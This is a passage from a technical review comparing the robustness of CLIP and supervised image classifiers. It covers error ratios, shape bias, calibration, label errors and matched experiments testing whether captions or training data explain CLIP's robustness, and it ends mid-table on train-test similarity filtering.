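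The ratio is a poor way to compare models whose overall accuracies differ by 18 points. No model can miss more than 100% of the images with a factor, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the model's overall error rate. That limit is 1/0.145 = 6.9 for a model with 85.5% accuracy and 1/0.33 = 3.0 for one with 67%. If a supervised model misses 40% of the images with some factor and a CLIP model misses 60%, their ratios are 2.8 and 1.8, so CLIP looks better even though it misses 20 more images in every hundred.

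The published results have the same problem. Vishniakov and colleagues report one summary ratio for each model. Multiplying that ratio by the model's overall error gives the model's approximate error on unusual photographs.

| Model | Overall error (%) | Error ratio | Error on factor images (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, supervised | 14.5 | 1.43 | 21 | 1.54 |
| ViT-Base, supervised | 14.5 | 1.45 | 21 | 1.57 |
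| ConvNeXt-Base, CLIP | 33.7 | 1.23 | 41 | 1.39 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 33.0 | 1.19 | 39 | 1.31 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, supervised | 17.1 | 1.48 | 25 | 1.64 |
| ConvNeXt-Huge, CLIP | 21.4 | 1.32 | 28 | 1.45 |

*(The last two columns are calculations that treat the summary ratio as a plain average over the factors.)*

The two base-sized CLIP models miss about twice as many of these photographs as the supervised models. The ratio also worsens as CLIP models improve. ConvNeXt-Huge, trained on the larger LAION-2B, misses far fewer unusual photographs than ConvNeXt-Base but has a higher ratio.

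The odds ratio avoids the ceiling. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the accuracy, and the odds ratio divides the odds on the factor's images by the odds on all images. Vishniakov and colleagues tested nine supervised and six CLIP models, including the other sizes. The odds ratios range from 1.54 to 1.65 for the supervised models and from 1.31 to 1.50 for the CLIP models. Even after this correction, unusual features seem to raise the odds of an error somewhat less for CLIP than for supervised models.

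Comparing factors within one model is also valid, because every factor has the same denominator. Texture remains the hardest factor for each of the four base models. The two CLIP models can be compared with each other because their accuracies are nearly equal, and so can the two supervised models. In both pairs, ConvNeXt and ViT had similar ratios on most factors. Only the claim that CLIP makes fewer mistakes on these photographs does not hold up.

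Chance also affects the ratios for the rarer factors. With 219 photographs for object blocking, a measured error rate of 30% has a margin of about 6 points either way. A supervised model's ratio divides that rate by an overall error of 14.5%, so the ratio has a margin of about 0.4 either way.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) is a larger study that controls for accuracy better. It compared 51 zero-shot and 32 fine-tuned CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models that were not trained on captions. For each of the ten factors with enough images, it plotted each model's accuracy on that factor against the model's overall accuracy. This applies effective robustness to single factors, so a model counts as robust to a factor if it is more accurate on those images than other models with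 the same overall accuracy.

| Zero-shot CLIP compared with other models | Factors |
|---|---|
| More robust | subcategory, smaller, color, shape, texture, larger |
| Less robust | pose, partial view |
| Similar | background |

*(Tu and colleagues do not place the tenth factor, pattern, in any of these groups.)*

The result on shape, subcategory and texture agrees with the ratios Vishniakov and colleagues reported. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) reports the same six factors for 84 zero-shot CLIP models, including some with low accuracy.

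Doing better on six of the ten factors does not make CLIP the better model overall. At equal overall accuracy, each extra photograph CLIP gets right must be offset by one it gets wrong elsewhere. If CLIP gains 5 points on the 878 texture photographs, it gets 44 more right. Getting 44 more wrong among the 39,862 pose photographs would lower its accuracy there by only 0.1 points. The table is therefore best read as showing where the two kinds of model make their errors.

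Plotting against overall accuracy may also leave a bias from zero-shot testing. Suppose a supervised model misses 14.5% of all photographs and 29% of those with unusual textures, a ratio of 2. If badly chosen class names turned a random fifth of its correct answers into errors, its overall error would rise to 31.6% and its texture error to 43.2%, so the ratio would drop to 1.4. If the original odds ratio were typical, other models with 31.6% overall error would miss about 53% of the texture photographs. The altered model would look 10 points more robust to texture, although its image features had not changed.

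Fine-tuned CLIP models learn ImageNet's classes from labelled photographs, so they offer a partial check on whether CLIP's advantages come from zero-shot testing. They were still more robust than other classifiers pretrained on large datasets to subcategory and shape, and also to pattern, but not to the other factors. The advantages on shape and subcategory are therefore the best supported. The advantages on texture, color, and smaller or larger objects might come from zero-shot testing, or they might be real strengths that fine-tuning removed.

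Another possible cause of CLIP's weakness on pose and partial views is how its training images were cropped. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that differed only in how their training photographs were altered. Stronger random cropping made the networks more robust to pose and partial views, while stronger colour changes made them less robust to pose. Tu and colleagues suspected that CLIP's image alterations had similar side effects. Four ConvNeXt-based CLIP models in their 2024 study trained on crops that kept at least 90% of each image, whereas the usual setting for the ResNet-50s allowed crops as small as 8%. If cropping is the cause, this weakness has little to do with captions or web images.

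A test by Vishniakov and colleagues gives mixed evidence of this weakness. They enlarged ImageNet photographs threefold and kept only the centre, which often cuts off part of the object. The CLIP ConvNeXt lost 33 points of accuracy, compared with 17 for the supervised ConvNeXt, but the CLIP and supervised ViTs both lost 31.

The source of the web images mattered more than their number. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to variation in shape than those trained on OpenAI's 400 million images, but less robust to variation in background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend. All of these models learned from captions with a contrastive loss, so this training method cannot explain why the LAION and OpenAI models differ.

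### Shape bias

Cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, test more directly whether a model relies on texture. People mostly classify them by shape. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It ignores answers that match neither, so unlike the error ratio, it does not use the model's overall error rate.

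| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, supervised | 85.5 | 33.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| ViT-Base, supervised | 85.5 | 39.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, CLIP | 66.3 | 45.9 | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 67.0 | 46.4 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Huge, supervised | 87.0 | 41.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
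| ViT-Huge, supervised | 87.2 | 57.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Huge, CLIP | 78.6 | 67.0 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| ViT-Huge, CLIP | 77.3 | 58.5 | 3.1 | 9.8 |

*(All values are from Vishniakov and colleagues. The base CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the huge ones on LAION-2B.)*

Both base CLIP models rely more on shape than their supervised counterparts, by 13 points for ConvNeXt and 7 for ViT. Among the huge models, the lead grows to 26 points for ConvNeXt but shrinks to 1 for ViT. Tu and colleagues also found stronger shape bias in CLIP models as a group, with both convolutional and transformer encoders.

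The cause of CLIP's strong shape bias is uncertain. Tu and colleagues suspected its training objective, matching images with text, and a fine-tuning experiment gives this some support. Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with an ordinary classification loss lowered its shape bias from 0.58 to 0.40, while fine-tuning on the same photographs with a contrastive loss left it at 0.56. But text is not necessary for a strong shape bias, as Vishniakov and colleagues point out with ViT-22B, the very large transformer from the kappa comparisons, whose shape bias reached 87%.

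Model size alone does not explain the difference either. Tu and colleagues compared two public CLIP models trained on the same 80 million LAION images. The larger model, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 0.54, which was 0.09 lower than that of the smaller ViT-B/32. The higher values for the huge CLIP models in the table may therefore reflect their larger training set.

### Confidence in wrong answers

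Errors do less harm if the model's confidence is low when it makes them. A calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. To measure departures from this, Vishniakov and colleagues sorted each model's answers into 15 bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The base CLIP models were overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet, they were worse calibrated than the supervised base models, but each huge CLIP model was better calibrated than its supervised counterpart. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP models were worse calibrated at both sizes, even though the base CLIP models classified more images correctly than the supervised ones.

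Calibration varies widely among CLIP models. Matthias Minderer and colleagues found OpenAI's models well calibrated in 2021, but Tu and colleagues found that models trained on LAION-80M were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models. Tu and colleagues corrected much of this variation simply by rescaling each model's scores, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had done for their ensembles. They fitted the rescaling on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, and afterwards zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including on shifted tests. Overconfidence therefore depends mostly on how a CLIP model scales its scores, and is weak evidence that the model fails on different images.

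### Absolute accuracy on shifted and synthetic images

Vishniakov and colleagues reported plain accuracy on the distribution-shifted tests. The supervised base models were generally more accurate, including on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

The supervised models here are much stronger than the ResNet-101 used in the 2021 comparison, and the CLIP models are weaker than OpenAI's best. This could explain why the results seem to contradict that comparison, in which CLIP led on every shifted test and by 74 points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is especially sensitive to such differences. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, tested 962 models and found that many with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored almost zero on ImageNet-A, while ImageNet-A accuracy rose quickly among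 models above 80%.

The CLIP models' lead on drawings and other renditions is more informative because higher general accuracy cannot explain it. They were 18 points behind on ordinary photographs.

PUG-ImageNet uses computer-generated scenes to vary an object's pose, size, texture and other properties one at a time. Averaged over these factors, the base supervised models scored 32.2% (ConvNeXt) and 29.4% (ViT), while the CLIP versions scored 27.0% and 25.2%. Among the huge models, CLIP scored higher, with 43.2% and 38.8% against 35.6% and 36.9% for the supervised models. The huge CLIP models were 8 to 10 points less accurate than the supervised ones on ImageNet, so their lead here is stronger evidence of a real difference than a low error ratio would be. It is unclear whether the lead comes from model size or from the larger LAION-2B dataset, because both changed together.

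### Newer tests of scale, viewpoint and occlusion

Two newer benchmarks cover some of the same factors, though neither repeats the ImageNet-X comparison. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 33,000 images with changed backgrounds and on versions with altered scale, viewpoint and other properties. Changes in scale and viewpoint both raised the error rate, scale more than viewpoint. Confusion between similar classes was the largest source of error throughout. There are no results for a supervised model, so it is unclear whether the weakness is particular to CLIP.

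*PoseBench* (2026) includes both kinds of model, but it tests whether image features can retrieve objects in a matching pose. On real photographs, CLIP models scored 0.63, supervised vision transformers 0.57 and DINOv2 0.74 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. Supervised transformers were also among the models whose scores fell most when much of the object was covered, which fits CLIP's lower error ratio for object blocking. CLIP's higher retrieval score than supervised transformers is compatible with its weakness on pose in Tu and colleagues' study, because a classifier should give the same answer whatever the pose, while retrieval requires features that distinguish poses.

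### Faulty labels

Some of the errors in all these comparisons come from faults in ImageNet. Peychev and colleagues wrote a procedure that sorts a model's errors by likely cause, starting with answers that are correct but do not match the label. Some classes overlap. For example, a "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so it is also a correct answer for a photograph labelled "African elephant". Other photographs show several objects but have only one label, such as a photograph of an ox near a barn and a fence. Class overlap accounted for up to 8.5% of a model's errors, and missing labels for up to 60%.

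The share of errors due to missing labels rose with accuracy, because better models make fewer real mistakes. Among models with equal accuracy on corrected labels, those pretrained on larger datasets made somewhat fewer severe, unexplained errors and confused similar classes somewhat more often. These results are weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP, since the study's models include a ConvNeXt pretrained on LAION-2B that had already learned ImageNet's labels through fine-tuning.

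Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, roughly twice the earlier estimate of 6%. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class.

Wrong labels make models' errors look more alike. If two models recognize a sidewinder that is labeled a horned viper in ImageNet, both are marked wrong. Suppose two models with 76% accuracy are both marked wrong on the 12% of photographs with incorrect labels, and their remaining errors are independent. Exactly one model would then be marked right on 20.7% of photographs, and their kappa would be 0.43 without any shared weakness in recognizing objects. The true effect is probably smaller, because some incorrect labels follow patterns that a supervised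 model can learn from the training photographs.

Photographs with several valid labels can have the opposite effect. Peychev and colleagues note that accurate ImageNet models learn which of the possible labels ImageNet tends to use. A zero-shot model has not been trained on those labels, so when a photograph shows an ox and a barn, it may name the barn while the supervised model names the ox, and only the supervised model is marked correct. Consistent with this, Volkov and colleagues found that their new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for supervised models and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which answer in words. Part of the larger gain may have arisen because the annotators could see suggestions from such models while they worked.

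Faulty labels also affect the comparison of factors. Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against a corrected set from 2020 and found them least accurate on the factors where models make the most errors. Some of the models' shared difficulty with texture and subcategory may therefore come from faulty labels. Faulty labels also raise the error ratio more for more accurate models. If they cause ten extra errors per hundred texture photographs for both kinds of model, they add 0.7 to the ratio of a model with 85.5% accuracy and 0.3 to that of a model with 67%.

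## Captions against class labels on the same images

The comparisons so far could not fully separate the effect of CLIP's web images from that of its captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained some models with captions and others with class labels on the same photographs to separate the two effects, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

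Fang and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the training distribution, the training captions, the test-time text prompts, and the contrastive loss. They left out architecture because Radford and colleagues had found that it made no difference to the robustness of their CLIP models.

They ruled out the number of images based on earlier work. When a model trains on a random part of a dataset, its accuracy falls on ordinary and shifted photographs together, so it stays on the same line as the model trained on the whole dataset. More images of the same kind therefore raise accuracy but not effective robustness. Applying this rule to OpenAI's private dataset of 400 million images is an extrapolation, since nobody had tested it there.

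### ImageNet photographs with their Flickr text

Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where people add titles, descriptions and tags. A 2011 release of ImageNet lists the web address of every image, so Fang and colleagues could look up the original text. They found 642,147 Flickr photographs, covering all of the 1,000 classes except "teddy bear". They kept the 463,622 that belonged to the standard training set and had no profanity in their text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has both a human label and a caption for every photograph. The median caption is 17 words long, and 94% contain the name of the photograph's class.

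Fang and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder once with CLIP's contrastive loss on the captions and once with an ordinary classification loss on the labels. The caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, and the label-trained model scored 48.7%. They also trained models with labels on smaller parts of the dataset, and two of these scored 29.3% and 33.8%. Interpolating between those two gives an estimate of how a label-trained model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would do on the shifted tests.

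| Test set | Captions (%) | Labels, all images (%) | Labels, at equal ImageNet accuracy (%) | Captions minus labels, at equal accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 48.7 | 31.5 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 25.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 21.6 | 11.9 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 10.8 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 | +2.2 |

*(The last two columns are calculations from the published accuracies.)*

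The last column gives the caption-trained model's effective robustness relative to models trained on the same photographs with class labels. It averages −0.4 points over the four tests. OpenAI's CLIP model with a ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 21 points relative to supervised ImageNet models. If captions alone produced robustness, the caption-trained model should have shown some of that gain.

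The caption-trained model's low accuracy comes mainly from the content of the captions. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a sentence made from the label, such as "A photo of a payphone", the model trained with the contrastive loss reached 50.5% accuracy, slightly more than the one trained with the classification loss. Putting this sentence before the original caption gave only 34.7%, so the rest of the text made the class harder to learn. The model trained on label sentences was no more robust than the label-trained model, scoring 7.5% on ImageNet-Sketch compared with 10.8%.

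CLIP's text encoder might also have learned something from its 400 million captions that it could not have learned from half a million. To test this, Fang and colleagues kept OpenAI's trained text encoder fixed and trained a new image encoder with it on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy rose to 38.3%, but average effective robustness, by the same interpolation, was zero.

The caption-trained models went through the data 32 times and the label-trained models 90 times, with different optimizers, so the training was not fully matched. A more serious limitation is that both models scored so low on some tests, especially ImageNet-Sketch, that a difference would be hard to see. ImageNet also contains few drawings, and a model can learn about sketches from a caption such as "sketch of a dog" only if the training set contains the sketch. This experiment therefore cannot show whether captions become useful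 when the training images are more varied.

### Web photographs with captions turned into labels

The reverse experiment starts with varied web photographs and removes most of the language. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues searched this text for the names and synonyms of ImageNet's classes. They kept a photograph only if its text named exactly one class, and used that class as its label. This left 1.69 million labelled photographs in 953 classes, which ranged in size from one photograph to 280,351.

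A network trained from scratch on these labels alone reached less than 6% accuracy on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues therefore took a transformer pretrained with SimCLR on all the YFCC photographs, without any text, and fine-tuned it on the 1.69 million labels with a classification loss. They compared it with a CLIP model of the same architecture, trained on all the photographs and their captions.

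| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Shifted average (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 | 53 |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matching | 35.7 | 18.8 | 53 |

*(The last column is a calculation.)*

Fang and colleagues show effective robustness only on plots, where the two models are close together and above the ImageNet models. CLIP is roughly 6.5 points above the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, and the SimCLR version roughly 6.2, if the shifted average covers the same five tests. Shi and colleagues' objection that using ImageNet as the reference test makes web-trained models look better than they are applies equally to both models, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

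This is stronger evidence against captions as the source of robustness than the ImageNet-Captions result, because training on these photographs does produce some robustness, and it remained almost unchanged without a text encoder or a loss that matches images with text. Text may still be necessary, since the labels came from the captions. The method was also sensitive to the amount of fine-tuning, which used only one pass through the labelled photographs. Five passes in an earlier version of the experiment lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 27.1%, probably because many of the labels are wrong.

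### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They changed the sentence templates, the source of the class names, and the number of templates and synonyms, and in some runs they surrounded the class name with random words. Some variations lowered accuracy sharply. Some of these also raised effective robustness, but no more than replacing a share of the model's answers with random guesses would have.

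Random guessing can raise effective robustness because the line is curved when plotted in ordinary percentages. On Crabbé and colleagues' line, a supervised model that scores 80% on ImageNet should score 39% on the shifted sets. If random guesses replaced a fifth of its answers, it would score 64% on ImageNet and 31% on the shifted sets. The line predicts only 26% at 64% on ImageNet, so the guessing would appear to add 5 points of effective robustness.

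To test whether the contrastive loss makes CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues evaluated SimCLR's successor and several related methods, all pretrained on ImageNet photographs without text. None had much effective robustness. This matches the kappa comparisons by Geirhos and colleagues, in which contrastive networks trained on ImageNet made much the same errors as supervised ones. A method that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image was somewhat more robust, for unknown reasons, but still far less robust than CLIP.

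After apparently ruling out the other four causes, Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. In their view, captions help indirectly by making a varied dataset much cheaper to collect, since nobody has to agree on a list of classes or pay annotators to apply it.

### Matched data at higher accuracy

Fang and colleagues reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when they trained on the original captions from ImageNet-Captions, or 38.3% when they also used OpenAI's text encoder. Their conclusion assumes that more accurate models would follow the same trend lines. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues doubted this in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), partly because newer architectures no longer fit the old trend. VOLO, a transformer from 2021, scored 55% on sketches and the older VGG-16 scored 25%,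 although both were trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs.

Feuer and colleagues made high accuracy possible with little data by reducing the task to 100 of ImageNet's classes. They assembled the JANuS collection from ImageNet-Captions, LAION, YFCC and OpenImages (a large set of Flickr photographs with human labels), and added over 50,000 photographs they had checked themselves. Each image has both a class label and a caption. They trained ResNet-50s with either CLIP's loss or a classification loss, using the same image alterations for both. They measured robustness as average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

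| Training images | Loss | Source of labels or text | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Shifted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 15,000 | classification | people | 61.8 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet, about 15,000 | contrastive | sentences made from people's labels | 57.7 | 23.3 |
| OpenImages | classification | people | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| OpenImages | contrastive | sentences made from people's labels | 69.4 | 39.9 |
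| OpenImages | classification | class names found in the web text | 36.9 | 17.9 |
| OpenImages | contrastive | web text | 26.0 | 11.8 |
| JANuS, 1.1 million | classification | people and a supervised network | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS, 1.1 million | contrastive | captions written by a model | 67.0 | 39.5 |

When the text contains the same information as the labels, the two losses give similar results, though the contrastive loss does slightly better on the shifted tests. With web text or machine-written captions, the contrastive models are much less accurate than the label-trained ones on both ordinary and shifted photographs. Feuer and colleagues concluded that accurate models trained on captions are less robust than those trained on labels. Their measure doesn't adjust for ordinary accuracy, so much of this gap may just be due to poor captions lowering accuracy overall. The results still don't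 support the idea that captions make a model robust.

Their label-trained models also show what changing the images does when the loss and architecture stay the same.

| Training images, all with class labels | Number | Ordinary (%) | V2 (%) | Sketch (%) | R (%) | A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 120,000 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 37.8 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet and OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 21.3 |
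| ImageNet and LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 35.0 |
| JANuS and more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 87.7 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 44.9 |

*(Numbers of images are approximate.)*

The second and third models are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The model trained with LAION images is 12 points more accurate on both sketches and renditions. It was trained on about twice as many images, but if quantity alone explained the gain, the model should have done better on the other tests too. Training on web images can therefore give a label-trained classifier part of CLIP's characteristic advantage on drawings, without captions or a contrastive loss.

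ImageNet and JANuS both have about 1.2 million images, so a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet offers another comparison. On the 100 classes, the ImageNet model scored 95.6% on ordinary photographs and 50.5% on the shifted tests, while the JANuS model scored 90.8% and 65.6%. JANuS has an advantage in this comparison because all its images belong to the 100 classes tested, while only about 120,000 of ImageNet's do.

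Feuer and colleagues claim that their model trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. Their model averaged 70.2% on the shifted tests, and the CLIP model scored 71.8%, averaged over ten different sets of 100 classes. But the results table lists their model as trained on labels generated by another CLIP model, the ViT-L/14. Their model therefore depended indirectly on caption training, and its score doesn't show that 2.4 million images would have been enough without CLIP. CLIP's labels probably don't explain all of the robustness, because Geirhos and colleagues gained none when they used them on ImageNet's own photographs. The 1.1-million-image model, which scored 65.5%, avoids this problem because its labels came from people and a supervised network.

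Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, caption-trained models had a reliable advantage on the 100 mixed classes, but not on the 1,000-class task or a task with 100 dog breeds. Above 400 million, caption-trained models may have had an advantage, but few models were available to compare. The largest label-trained models used only half as much data as the largest caption-trained ones, and their architectures differed too, so it remains unclear whether captions have an advantage over labels at CLIP's scale.

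Results on the dog breeds show a difference in errors that a single robustness score would hide. A ResNet-50 trained on YFCC's captions recognized 74.1% of photographs from the 100 mixed classes but only 8.6% of those from the 100 breeds. People are more likely to write "dog" than "Border terrier" in a caption, so the model learns broad categories much better than breeds. This could also help explain why Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found CLIP weaker than a supervised network on ImageNet's natural classes. However, their CLIP model had a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels, which should have reduced the problem.

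### Differences between web sources

If the training distribution matters most, different parts of the web should produce different kinds of robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used the same method to train ResNet-50 CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million images from each: YFCC, LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Wikipedia, selected Reddit forums (RedCaps), and Conceptual Captions, which contains images and their text descriptions from web pages.

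Models trained on the six sources all followed the same line on ImageNet-V2 but diverged on the other tests. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on renditions. No source was best on every test, and Wikipedia's careful curation gave it no general advantage.

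Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of YFCC and LAION. With 7.5 million images from each, the models' line lay between the lines for the two sources alone. Doubling the training set to all 30 million images did not move the line. Varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models produced nearly the same line as training one model on the mixture. At a given ImageNet accuracy, a mixed model was therefore less accurate on the shifted test than a model trained on the better source alone.

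A simplified mathematical model reproduces this. Suppose there are only two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an image is a list of numbers x = yθ + noise. The vector θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding directions in the ordinary and shifted tests. The numbers ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strongly the signal stands out from the noise in each test. For a linear classifier trained on many such images,

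Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ [ cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁ ) ] × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ stretches the ends of the accuracy scale, much as the logit does. The fraction in square brackets is the slope of the line. The number of training images and the details of the training algorithm affect both accuracies but cancel out of the slope, so it depends only on how closely the training data resemble each test. If the slope is 0.5, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy scores 69% on the shifted test, and if the slope is 0.25, it scores 60%. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the slope for the mixture falls between the slopes for each source.

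The simplification makes dilution almost unavoidable, because the classifier can separate the classes along only one direction. A large network can learn separate features for photographs and drawings, but the experiments with real networks still gave the same result, at least up to 30 million images. Nguyen and colleagues expected the result to hold for larger datasets because the developers of OpenCLIP had reported that models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's.

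Which images a dataset contains seems to matter more for robustness than how varied they are. A mixture of YFCC and LAION is more diverse than either source, but models trained on it are less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Feuer and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the LAION images helped mainly with drawings and other renditions. These findings refine Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from a "more diverse" training distribution.

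### Learning from web images without captions

The SimCLR model trained on YFCC still took its labels from captions. More recent models learn from web images without text. According to Feuer and colleagues, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that captions can still help. Their contrastive image-text models transferred to new tasks more robustly than SimCLR when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

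*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2's student-teacher method. Both models were trained on the same images for the same number of passes, with the same optimizer and learning rate, but only CLIP received the captions. Their robustness was comparable, which supports Fang and colleagues. CLIP was clearly better at fine-grained recognition. This is consistent with the poor results on dog breeds, because a model can learn less about breeds from captions than from class labels, but still more than from images alone.

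Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP models on 2 billion web images with captions, and DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, on the same images without text. A linear classifier on the largest Web-DINO, with 7 billion parameters, reached 86.5% on ImageNet, about the same as the 86.4% for the largest public CLIP model trained on data from the same source. When they used the Web-DINO method to train on ImageNet's photographs instead of web images, the linear classifier's accuracy was lower, even on ImageNet's own test.

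Fan and colleagues mainly compared the image encoders by connecting each one to a language model and asking it questions about images. At 2 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% and Web-DINO 50.8%, and CLIP's lead came mostly from questions that involve reading text or charts. Web-DINO's average rose to 53.4% when they trained it only on the half of the images that contain writing, and to 53.7% when they used only the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents. Here too, changing the training images removed an advantage that seemed to come from captions. However, neither question answering nor ordinary ImageNet accuracy measures performance on the shifted tests.

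In 2023, Oquab and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a large CLIP model on those tests, though the two were trained on different data. The CLIP model was trained on LAION-2B. They fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of each model. DINOv2 did better on ImageNet-A but worse on renditions and sketches. One possible reason is that its web images had been selected for their similarity to curated datasets, which contain mostly photographs.

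By 2025, the gap on drawings had closed. Siméoni and colleagues found DINOv3 comparable on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, two of the strongest models trained with image-text pairs. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it was slightly behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2. It scored 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, 6 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 higher on ObjectNet. So captions are not necessary for high accuracy on these tests, but we can't estimate what they would have added, because DINOv3 is larger and was trained on different data.

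Models with comparable robustness can still misclassify different images. *Data or Language Supervision* gives some reason to expect this from CLIP and DINO. CLIP tends to give two images similar features if they show the same kind of object or contain the same text, while DINO's features depend more on colour and visual style. None of these matched experiments reports kappa or error inconsistency between a caption-trained model and one trained without captions, so the overlap between their errors on individual photographs is unknown.

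## Images unlike anything in the web training data

The matched experiments show that CLIP's advantage on drawings comes mainly from its training images, but not how those images help. A model trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures might learn to recognize objects in styles it has never encountered. Or CLIP might have trained on many sketches, paintings and toys, so that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are unfamiliar only to a supervised ImageNet model. One way to find out is to retrain CLIP without such images.

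### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues first searched LAION-400M for the closest match to each test image. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings in a trained CLIP model, which is high when the images show similar things in a similar style. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized 35% of the sketches that had no similar counterpart there and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

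This correlation might arise because common objects are both easier to recognize and more likely to have a lookalike on the web. To test the effect directly, the researchers changed the training data. They reduced LAION-400M to about 200 million images by dropping near-repetitions and added ImageNet's training photographs. Then, for each test image t, they deleted every LAION image x that was more similar to t than any ImageNet training photograph z:

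delete x if s(x, t) > max_z s(z, t)

After filtering, the test images are, by this measure, as different from CLIP's training data as they are from ImageNet. The researchers trained a new ViT-B/32 on each filtered dataset.

| Test set used for filtering | LAION images removed | ImageNet (%) | Sketch (%) | R (%) | A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
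| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 22.7 | 43.7 |
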